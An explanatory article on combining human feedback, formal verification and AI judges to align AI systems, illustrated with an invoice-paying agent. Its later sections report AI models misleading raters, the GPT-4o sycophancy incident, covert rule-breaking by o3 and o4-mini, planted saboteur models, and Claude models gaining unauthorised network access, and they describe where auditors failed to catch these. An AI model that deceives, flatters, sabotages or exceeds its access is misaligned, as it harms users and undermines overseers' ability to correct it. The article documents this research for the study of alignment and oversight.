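# Combining human feedback, formal verification and AI-assisted safety reasoning to align AI systems

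## The three approaches and why they are combined

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what the people it serves and affects would endorse. Definitions differ, and some are incompatible. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, uses a common definition, under which a system's goals, values and behaviours should match what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still cannot say what goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so in practice most alignment research concerns behaviour alone.

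"Endorse" is a stronger requirement than "intend". A company may intend its payment software to make every small supplier wait 90 days to be paid, but the suppliers, whom the software also affects, would be unlikely to endorse that. People disagree about what to endorse. The *Singapore Consensus* calls this disagreement fundamentally unsolvable, though it notes that institutions manage it with procedures, such as voting, that most people accept.

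Researchers use or propose three ways to check whether an AI system is aligned. In human feedback, people judge what the system does. In formal verification, someone proves mathematically that the system has a stated property. In AI-assisted safety reasoning, other AI systems do part of the checking. The argument for combining them is that each lacks something the others can supply. A proof needs a correct statement of what people want, a person needs help with work too long or technical to read, and an AI system that judges another needs a check from something that does not make the same mistakes.

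Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its invoices. The agent is a language model that has access to the invoice inbox and purchase order records and can instruct the bank to make payments. It handles 3,000 invoices a month under one rule: never pay a supplier more than was ordered. In a typical case, the company has ordered 100 chairs at £40 each and receives an invoice for £4,000, which the agent matches to the order and pays.

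### Human feedback

Training on human feedback relies on raters, people who judge or compare an AI system's outputs. In the usual form, raters look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the system to score well on those predictions. This changes the system's behaviour and also produces an automatic score that can stand in for the raters on outputs they never saw.

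Suppose the chair supplier's invoice is for £4,200, including £200 for delivery that nobody ordered. The agent could pay £4,000 and write to the supplier about the rest, or pay nothing and leave the invoice unanswered for a month. The rule allows both. Almost any rater would prefer the first, and could say so without having written a policy on disputed delivery charges. Human feedback is very attractive because people can often recognise good conduct that they could not define or produce themselves.

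*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) says the method relies on two strong assumptions: that raters recognise good performance, and that the model of their preferences represents those preferences faithfully. The first fails easily in the example. If a criminal has slipped a new account number into the invoice, the payment looks to a hurried rater exactly like an honest one. This training also makes bad behaviour less likely without ruling it out, so no number of comparisons can guarantee the company that a payment will never exceed its order.

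### Formal verification

Formal verification can provide that guarantee under certain conditions. It begins with a specification, a precise statement in logic or code of the property to prove. For the invoice agent, the specification might say that the sum of all payments against a purchase order never exceeds that order's total. Someone then proves that a mathematical description of the system satisfies the specification in every case. A proof checker, a small conventional program, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, whether a mathematician or another AI system.

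No one can currently prove this about the language model itself. The *Singapore Consensus* states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. The company doesn't need such a proof if it places a short conventional program, a gate, between the agent and the bank. For each order, the gate stores the amount ordered, O, and the amount paid so far, P. When the agent requests a payment of x, the gate forwards the request and raises P by x only if P + x ≤ O.

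The proof starts with P at zero, so P ≤ O. Suppose P ≤ O holds before some request. If the gate refuses the request, P doesn't change. If the gate forwards it, the new total is P + x, which the gate has already checked is at most O. P ≤ O still holds in both cases, so it holds after any number of requests, whatever the agent asks for. If the company has already paid £3,000 towards the chairs, the gate refuses a request for another £1,200 because the total would exceed O.

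Testing cannot deliver this kind of result, because it covers only the cases somebody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for several months before release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

The proof assumes that the gate is the agent's only route to the bank, that the order record is correct, and that the gate finishes with one request before it takes the next. If the agent can find the password to the bank's website, the first assumption fails, and the theorem no longer offers protection even though it remains true. The theorem also covers only amounts, so a payment of £4,000 to a thief would satisfy it. Systems engineers separate two questions, which the *Singapore Consensus* puts as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?". A proof can answer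 the first, but people have to judge whether the rule captures what the company wants. This rule has flaws, including that it does not cover chairs that never arrive.

### AI-assisted safety reasoning

AI-assisted safety reasoning is the use of AI systems to judge, test, explain or improve the safety of AI systems. Much of it relies on an AI judge, a language model that assesses another system's output or behavior. The judge is given the material to assess and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "look for signs of fraud", and it returns a verdict or a score, often with reasons.

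In the chair example, the invoice has the right order number and total, and a covering email says the supplier has changed banks. The gate would let this payment through because the order number and total are correct, and nobody has written a rule about misspelt addresses. An AI judge with access to past correspondence compares the email with the supplier's earlier ones and flags that the account number is new and that the sender's address differs from the usual one by a single letter. The judge can do this without a specific rule, and it can read all 3,000 invoices every month.

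The judge cannot establish that its own verdicts are right. Like the agent, it is a learned system with no formal proof that it is correct, and a fluent explanation does not show that it reached a verdict for the reasons it gives. If the company built both on the same language model, an email that deceives the agent may well deceive the judge too.

### What each approach needs from the others

At two minutes an invoice, the raters would need 100 hours to read a month's 3,000 payments. If one of those payments is fraudulent, a random sample of 30, which takes an hour to read, has a one per cent chance of including it. Hiring more raters would solve that problem at a cost, but it would not solve the other difficulty listed in the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), which is that some of what AI systems produce, such as complex code, is hard for people to evaluate at all. *Modeling Human Beliefs about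 AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the observation that human feedback becomes less reliable as systems grow more capable. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a system whose work it could not check unaided.

An AI judge can rank the month's payments by suspicion and pass the top 30 to the raters, who can then spend their hour on those. The raters can also check the judge. A rater who is unsure about the new bank account can phone the supplier on a number the company has held for years. The call provides evidence that neither language model had, so it checks the judge better than a second reading of the same email would.

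The proof depends on people, because somebody has to say what the rule is and check that the formal version matches it. An AI system could draft the specification from the company's payment policy, but somebody would still have to check the draft. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, considered having a model learn the specification from user feedback, but conceded that a correctness proof is then only as useful as the learned specification is accurate. In return, a proof saves others from having to check for a whole class of error. With the gate in place, neither the raters nor the judge need to check for overpayment.

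The AI judge's weakness is that it shares errors with the agent, and this is the hardest of these weaknesses to repair. Suppose the agent falls for one forged email in ten and the judge misses one in ten. If their errors are independent, one forgery in a hundred gets past both. If they fail on the same emails, one in ten gets past both, and the judge adds no protection. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same calculation for redundant components in general, and their favourable result also depends on independence. The gate does not read emails, so no email can deceive it. It will not stop the forged invoice, but it limits the loss on that order to £4,000 even when the agent, judge and rater are all deceived.

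Combining the checks still leaves cases that all of them miss. Suppose an employee enters a false purchase order for a supplier that does not exist. The gate takes the order total from the record, the judge finds matching paperwork, and the rater sees nothing odd. Although the three checks work differently, they all miss the problem because they rely on the same false record.

### How the idea developed

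Learning from people's ratings and rankings is older than today's language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites work from 2011 onwards, some of it on control tasks with only four degrees of freedom, and its own contribution was to apply the method at a larger scale. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, typically taking three to five seconds per choice. For most of the tasks, between 30 minutes and five hours of this was enough, with feedback on less than one per cent of the system's interactions. The researchers also used about an hour of comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a workable formula.

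*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) had already raised the worry that people would not be able to keep up. It described scalable oversight with the example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot's owner might really want a result that would please someone who inspected the room for hours, but nobody can inspect every training run that closely. Training therefore has to use signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot can satisfy that one by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper also recommends formal verification for parts of a system, perhaps with the help of other machine learning systems, and warns that when developers combine several measures of success, some bad behaviour may defeat all of them at once. It makes these suggestions in passing, as part of a long list, but it contains the main ingredients of the later proposals.

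Leike and colleagues put the approaches into one research plan two years later. A system learns from users' feedback what they want. When the work is too hard for users to evaluate, they get help from assistants produced by earlier rounds of the same training. To judge a novel, for example, a user would have one assistant summarise the plot and another check the grammar. Formal verification is one of several ways the plan offers to justify trust in the resulting system. The plan assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by early assistants would grow into large ones in later rounds. Two related proposals from the same year are iterated amplification, which builds supervision of hard tasks out of supervision of easy ones, and debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner.

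Language models then made the AI judge practical. Constitutional AI (2022) replaced part of the human feedback with feedback from a model applying written principles. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on the test tasks than either the assistant or people working alone. Later results have been less uniform. In 2024, experiments tested whether weaker language models could judge stronger ones. According to the summary in *The Oversight Game* (2025), this worked in some conditions but failed once the gap in ability became too large.

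Proofs went from a marginal to a central part of these plans in 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of designs called Guaranteed Safe AI and a British research programme, Safeguarded AI, took a similar approach. One motive is the volume of AI-written code, which already outpaces human review. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training language models to write verified programs, counts machine-checked proof among the few safeguards that can grow as fast as that code. The thesis does not claim to have closed the gap between a written specification and verified code.

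By 2025, researchers were asking how much combining methods helps. The *Singapore Consensus* calls it promising to combine several control strategies and try to estimate their joint chance of success. As far as outsiders can see, practice lags behind the proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is still no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

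## How training on human feedback works and where it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on raters' comparisons of answers, using a reward model, which learns to predict the raters' choices. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers.

RLHF can go wrong because raters cannot tell a good response from a bad one, because they disagree about what is good, or because the reward model makes mistakes on responses unlike those the raters compared. More data can fix only the last of these problems.

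### From comparisons to a trained model

To turn raters' choices between two responses, A and B, into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. If a share p of raters picks A, the formula implies a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)). The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers adjust it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The scores have no absolute meaning, since adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the probabilities.

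Developers then train the language model to score well, with a penalty for leaving the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) for the trained model's probability. The training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the models drift apart. The number β sets the price of drifting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who use β for the inverse of this price, give the exact solution:

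π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy π* is the best one because the objective can be rewritten as β ln Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*. Real training adjusts a network in small steps toward this policy and only gets near it.

### How a small error grows

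Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent whether the company has paid a bill, and the records don't show the answer. The correct response is that the agent cannot tell. A wrong response, "Yes, on 3 March", sounds better, and raters who have no access to the records pick it 60% of the time. The wrong response's reward is therefore higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

Under the formula for π*, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.405/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the starting model gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, the raters' mild preference for that answer leads the fully trained model to give it about 75% of the time.

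A larger β would help here, but it would also weaken everything else the model learns from the feedback. At β = 1, the wrong answer's share rises only from 5% to about 7%. But a good response that raters prefer nine times in ten would then gain by a factor of only 9, compared with about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a bad kind of response more common exactly when the starting model's bad responses have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than its other responses. Because the exponential gives high rewards much more weight, a few bad responses with very high rewards can make the bad kind more common even if its average reward is lower. The effect is small when the starting model almost never gives the bad response.

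Developers can also use a reward model without retraining anything, by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, best-of-N, uses only the order of the scores, so a small difference matters as much as a large one. If the wrong answer about the bill always scores slightly above the correct one, best-of-N with 16 responses from the starting model returns the wrong answer 56% of the time.

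### A reward model that errs outside its data

Even with perfect raters, the reward model would be imperfect, because it has data only on the responses they compared and has to extrapolate to everything else. Training searches for responses with high scores, and it will find some that the reward model scores too highly. Past some point, the responses get worse as their scores rise, which researchers call over-optimisation.

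Measuring this with people would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues therefore had a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the raters. They fitted a second reward model to its choices, optimised against the second, and tracked the score from the first. The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, with d the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curve was

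R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data behind it. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back at zero when d = e^(a/b). Training that goes about 2.7 times as far as the peak, measured by d, therefore loses everything it had gained.

Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, but they overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits them well, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. It also reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length. If raters tended to favour the longer of two short emails, such a model may write emails longer than any the raters saw.

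More data fixes this fault if it covers the responses the model now gives. If the raters compared only replies about invoices under £10,000, the company can have them compare replies about larger invoices, so that the reward model no longer has to extrapolate. How much data a developer needs is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no law for it as clean as the one for the reward model's size. Each further round of training can also lead the model to give responses that nobody has compared yet.

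### Raters who cannot tell

If raters cannot tell which answer is right and guess, their choices average 50%, the reward gap is zero, and training does not change the odds of either answer. The damage comes from errors that consistently favor one kind of answer. With 100 comparisons of the two answers about the bill, the observed preference for the wrong one would usually fall between 50% and 70%. With 10,000, it would usually fall between 59% and 61%, so the extra data only makes the reward model fit the error more precisely. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues assumes unlimited data, and the full bias remains.

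The best-known experiment on this fault is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers, who had the story, got three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which ten students of computer science or electronic engineering could run and test for up to ten minutes. People approved the model's outputs more often after it was trained, although correctness barely improved. They also accepted far more of the wrong outputs.

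| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model fitted to judgements of such answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model fitted to general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

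These figures need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The language model saw only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore do little to reward correct answers, and it rewarded answers that sounded correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from roughly 52% to 50%.

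The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. They replied that those judges had other aids. The team repaired only the version with general preferences and did not rerun the part with people. They also found that the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much that mattered.

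The experiment is still good evidence about training against a judge who cannot check the answer, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people by default. It also suggests the remedy, since giving the judge and the model enough information changed the result. More comparisons by a judge who didn't have the story would have changed nothing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds weaker evidence. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, while on political questions weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. Those increases measure changes in language, not whether anyone believed something false as a result.

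Raters may also get worse as they work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who approve an agent's actions all day stop looking closely. If a clerk starts approving any payment with a confident summary, and the company trains the agent on those approvals, the agent learns to write confident summaries, which make the next clerk less likely to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues argue from research on automation and do not measure this feedback loop.

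### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user who is wrong, or giving flattery that the user hasn't earned. In the clearest public case, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began a rollback on 28 April that took about a day. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

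OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it made several changes at once, so the effect of the ratings can't be separated from that of the other changes. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users also differ from comparisons by paid raters, because a user whose business plan has just been called brilliant has a personal reason to approve of the response.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the same pressure in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score, and best-of-N selection made a model more sycophantic. On the rest, the corrections scored higher and selection made the model less sycophantic.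 Stronger optimisation increased both effects.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined how much raters prefer responses that agree with the user. They used a language model to grade agreement in three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, the response that raters preferred was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 15.8% and 14.3% in Community Alignment. The rest were ties. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak and note that it is often largest where the user is right.

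Even a weak preference for agreement is a concern. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two collections, close to the 60% in the unpaid bill example. If a reward model learned a general preference for agreement from such data, training would amplify it. The data show that agreeable responses have a small lead, but not that reward models learn such a crude, general preference from it.

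Raters are not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, taken from successive stages of training. Every model moved towards a claim in the prompt, even before any training on feedback. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models trained only on general text mostly kept a correct answer, while those with later training dropped it more often. This was already true after training on example answers, before any training on preferences. Training on preferences then made the Tülu-3 models give in less often and the OLMo-2 models more often.

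The problem remains in 2026, though its size depends on the test. Yao and colleagues found that when the user named a wrong alternative, the later-stage models changed their answers on 61–100% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none of these models reason before answering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Better raters would not directly remove this effect, because it comes from what the model reads during use.

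### Raters who disagree

Some disagreement between raters is error. In the programming study, two people's verdicts on the same program had a correlation of only 0.63, although each program either passed all its tests or didn't. Other disagreement has no correct answer. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer that the invoice agent write brisk emails to suppliers, and 40% always prefer warm ones. The Bradley-Terry model gives each email a single score, so it fits the same gap of ln 1.5 as it would if every rater chose the brisk email 60% of the time. If the agent starts out writing both kinds equally often, training at β = 0.1 makes it write the brisk email 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters prefer the warm one.

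More comparisons from the same people would measure the 60:40 split more exactly, but they cannot settle whose taste should prevail. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default "can't capture every preference" among ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week at the time. A developer can offer several styles, or decide openly how to weigh one group against another. Both require knowing who gave which answer, which a single pooled score does not record.

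Different groups of raters can favor opposite behavior. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at cases where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to an open website vote, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people across five countries to study differences in values, it trailed by 2.3 points. The two projects also used different prompts and instructions, so the difference in raters may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who used only one of these sources would not see that the other favored the opposite kind of response.

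Raters can also agree and still be wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters share working conditions, which can push their judgements the same way. If everyone is rushing to meet the same quota, they may all pick the shorter answer, and a quality check based on disagreement will miss the problem.

### What people convey without writing it down

These faults are serious, but writing down what good behaviour is has faults too. In the programming experiment, the reward came from a written rule, to pass the two simplest tests, rather than from a reward model that learned from people. The trained model often wrote programs that satisfied the evaluators' simple tests but were still wrong. A rule that replaces raters has to be right, and nobody knows how to write one for much of what people want from an assistant. The backflip that Christiano and colleagues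 taught their simulated robot is a small example, and tact in an email to a supplier is much harder to specify.

The repaired version of the story experiment gives some direct evidence for human feedback. Its reward model had learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers and had been given no rule for reading comprehension, yet training against it raised accuracy on questions about stories by 23 points.

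The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. None of the tests that could have held up its release measured sycophancy. But some expert testers, who had spent more time and attention on the model than a user spends on a thumbs-up, reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Developers can give raters AI help, replace some of them with AI judges, or limit what training may change, but somebody would still have had to notice this fault and say that it mattered.

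## AI systems that judge and improve the safety of other AI systems

Developers now give AI systems much of the work of rating, testing and correcting other AI systems. A model can label training data, reason about a safety policy before it answers, test another model before release, or run alignment experiments with little human help. These uses work best when the work can be checked without relying on an AI system's opinion, such as by a test with a fixed scoring rule or a person who reads the evidence.

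### Feedback guided by written principles

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. People wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, and a model applied them.

In the first of two training stages, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model gives two answers to each request, and a feedback model picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic then uses ordinary RLHF with these AI choices in place of human ones, though it still uses human comparisons to train the model to be helpful.

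For the invoice agent, a principle might be "prefer the reply that claims no more than the records show". If the company changes its mind, it can edit the principle and rerun the labelling without hiring raters again. *Constitutional AI* gives this as one motive for the method, and another is that anyone can read the rules. Human evaluators found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. Too much training made the replies harsh or filled them with stock reassurances, so over-optimisation occurs with AI labels too.

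A principle specifies what the feedback model should prefer, but doesn't supply the facts needed to apply it. If the feedback model has no access to the payment records, it is no better able to judge whether the answer is true than the raters who preferred "Yes, on 3 March" 60% of the time.

### Reasoning about a policy before answering

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant safety policy and apply it in written reasoning before it answers. OpenAI gives a model a request together with the part of the policy that covers it, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that can see the policy picks the good examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the selected examples, so it has to learn the policy itself. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the judge scores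 only the answers, because scoring the reasoning might teach the model to write reasoning that looks good but leaves out what matters.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a stress test of this method. They wrote a short policy against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on it. In 26 evaluations that differed a lot from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. At o3's reduced rate, an agent that faced 3,000 situations like those in the evaluations each month would still act covertly about 12 times, though most invoices would not create such a situation.

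The fall in covert actions may overstate the improvement, since some of it may depend on the models recognising a test. The models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and did so more often after the training. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added such remarks to the models' reasoning, and more common when they removed them.

### AI auditors

An AI auditor looks for bad behaviour that nobody has described in advance. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri starts from an instruction such as "see whether the model hides a mistake from its manager". One model plays the manager and the office software over several turns, and another scores the transcript.

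In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit finds a model they knew to be bad. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and left two others benign. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five correctly and estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company.

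The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear sabotage by the other two and almost always recorded it in its notes on individual transcripts, but the summary and average scores didn't reflect this evidence. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average rises only to 2.08. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. All five models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues believe the auditor would have succeeded without the researcher if the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones.

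That was an easy case, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Anthropic had earlier run a similar game in which four teams of researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective. Misbehaviour that nobody planted has been even harder to catch. In 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises that should have been cut off from the internet. Audits before release had not found misalignment this severe, and they had never included an exercise that had mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted limits.

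The search for these incidents shows why developers need AI auditors and how those auditors can miss things. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on a search by an AI agent, which overlooked the set containing the fourth incident. A wider scan covered about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At two minutes each, a person would need about 150 working years to review them. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, which is reassuring only as far as its review is reliable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also cites a case in which Anthropic's automated evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in a test version of a model that readily joined a simulated cyberattack.

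### Agents that do alignment research

AI agents can also try to repair the faults that auditors find. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment on how a weak model can train a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability the training closed. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80%, a trained model that gets 75% has closed 15 of the 20 points, so the score is 0.75.

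According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers scored 0.23 on the task after seven days. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code. It may work only on small open models, since it gave no statistically significant improvement on Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.

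The largest study so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In it, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time, in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

| Failure | What the tests penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise |
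| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps for a needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, what the model has shown it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the content |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
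| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when the model does not know |

After other agents had surveyed the literature, five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model, and the result went onto a shared leaderboard. The agents repeated this until the scores stopped rising, for at most 48 hours.

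Each failure had three to five benchmarks, standard tests with a fixed scoring procedure. For each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which is lower when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of about 0.36, and a single share of zero makes the score zero. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

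Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to Petri audits. Optimising against only one benchmark did not produce gains that generalised. These results are good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and did more than learn the tests.

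#### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, the team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, which the team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

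Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the humans. The agents' figure averages their best results over several runs, while the human figure averages six people's proposals, good and bad. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues call this a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and the measurements had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best would appear to close about 58%. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

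The team also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well. But every run began with a survey of human research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. When the team removed the literature survey from a single run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

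In the last experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced training data for an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, and Anthropic's full training has to address far more than ten failures.

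The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the results better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

### When there is no score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables has changed. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments to answer each question, and the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the result.

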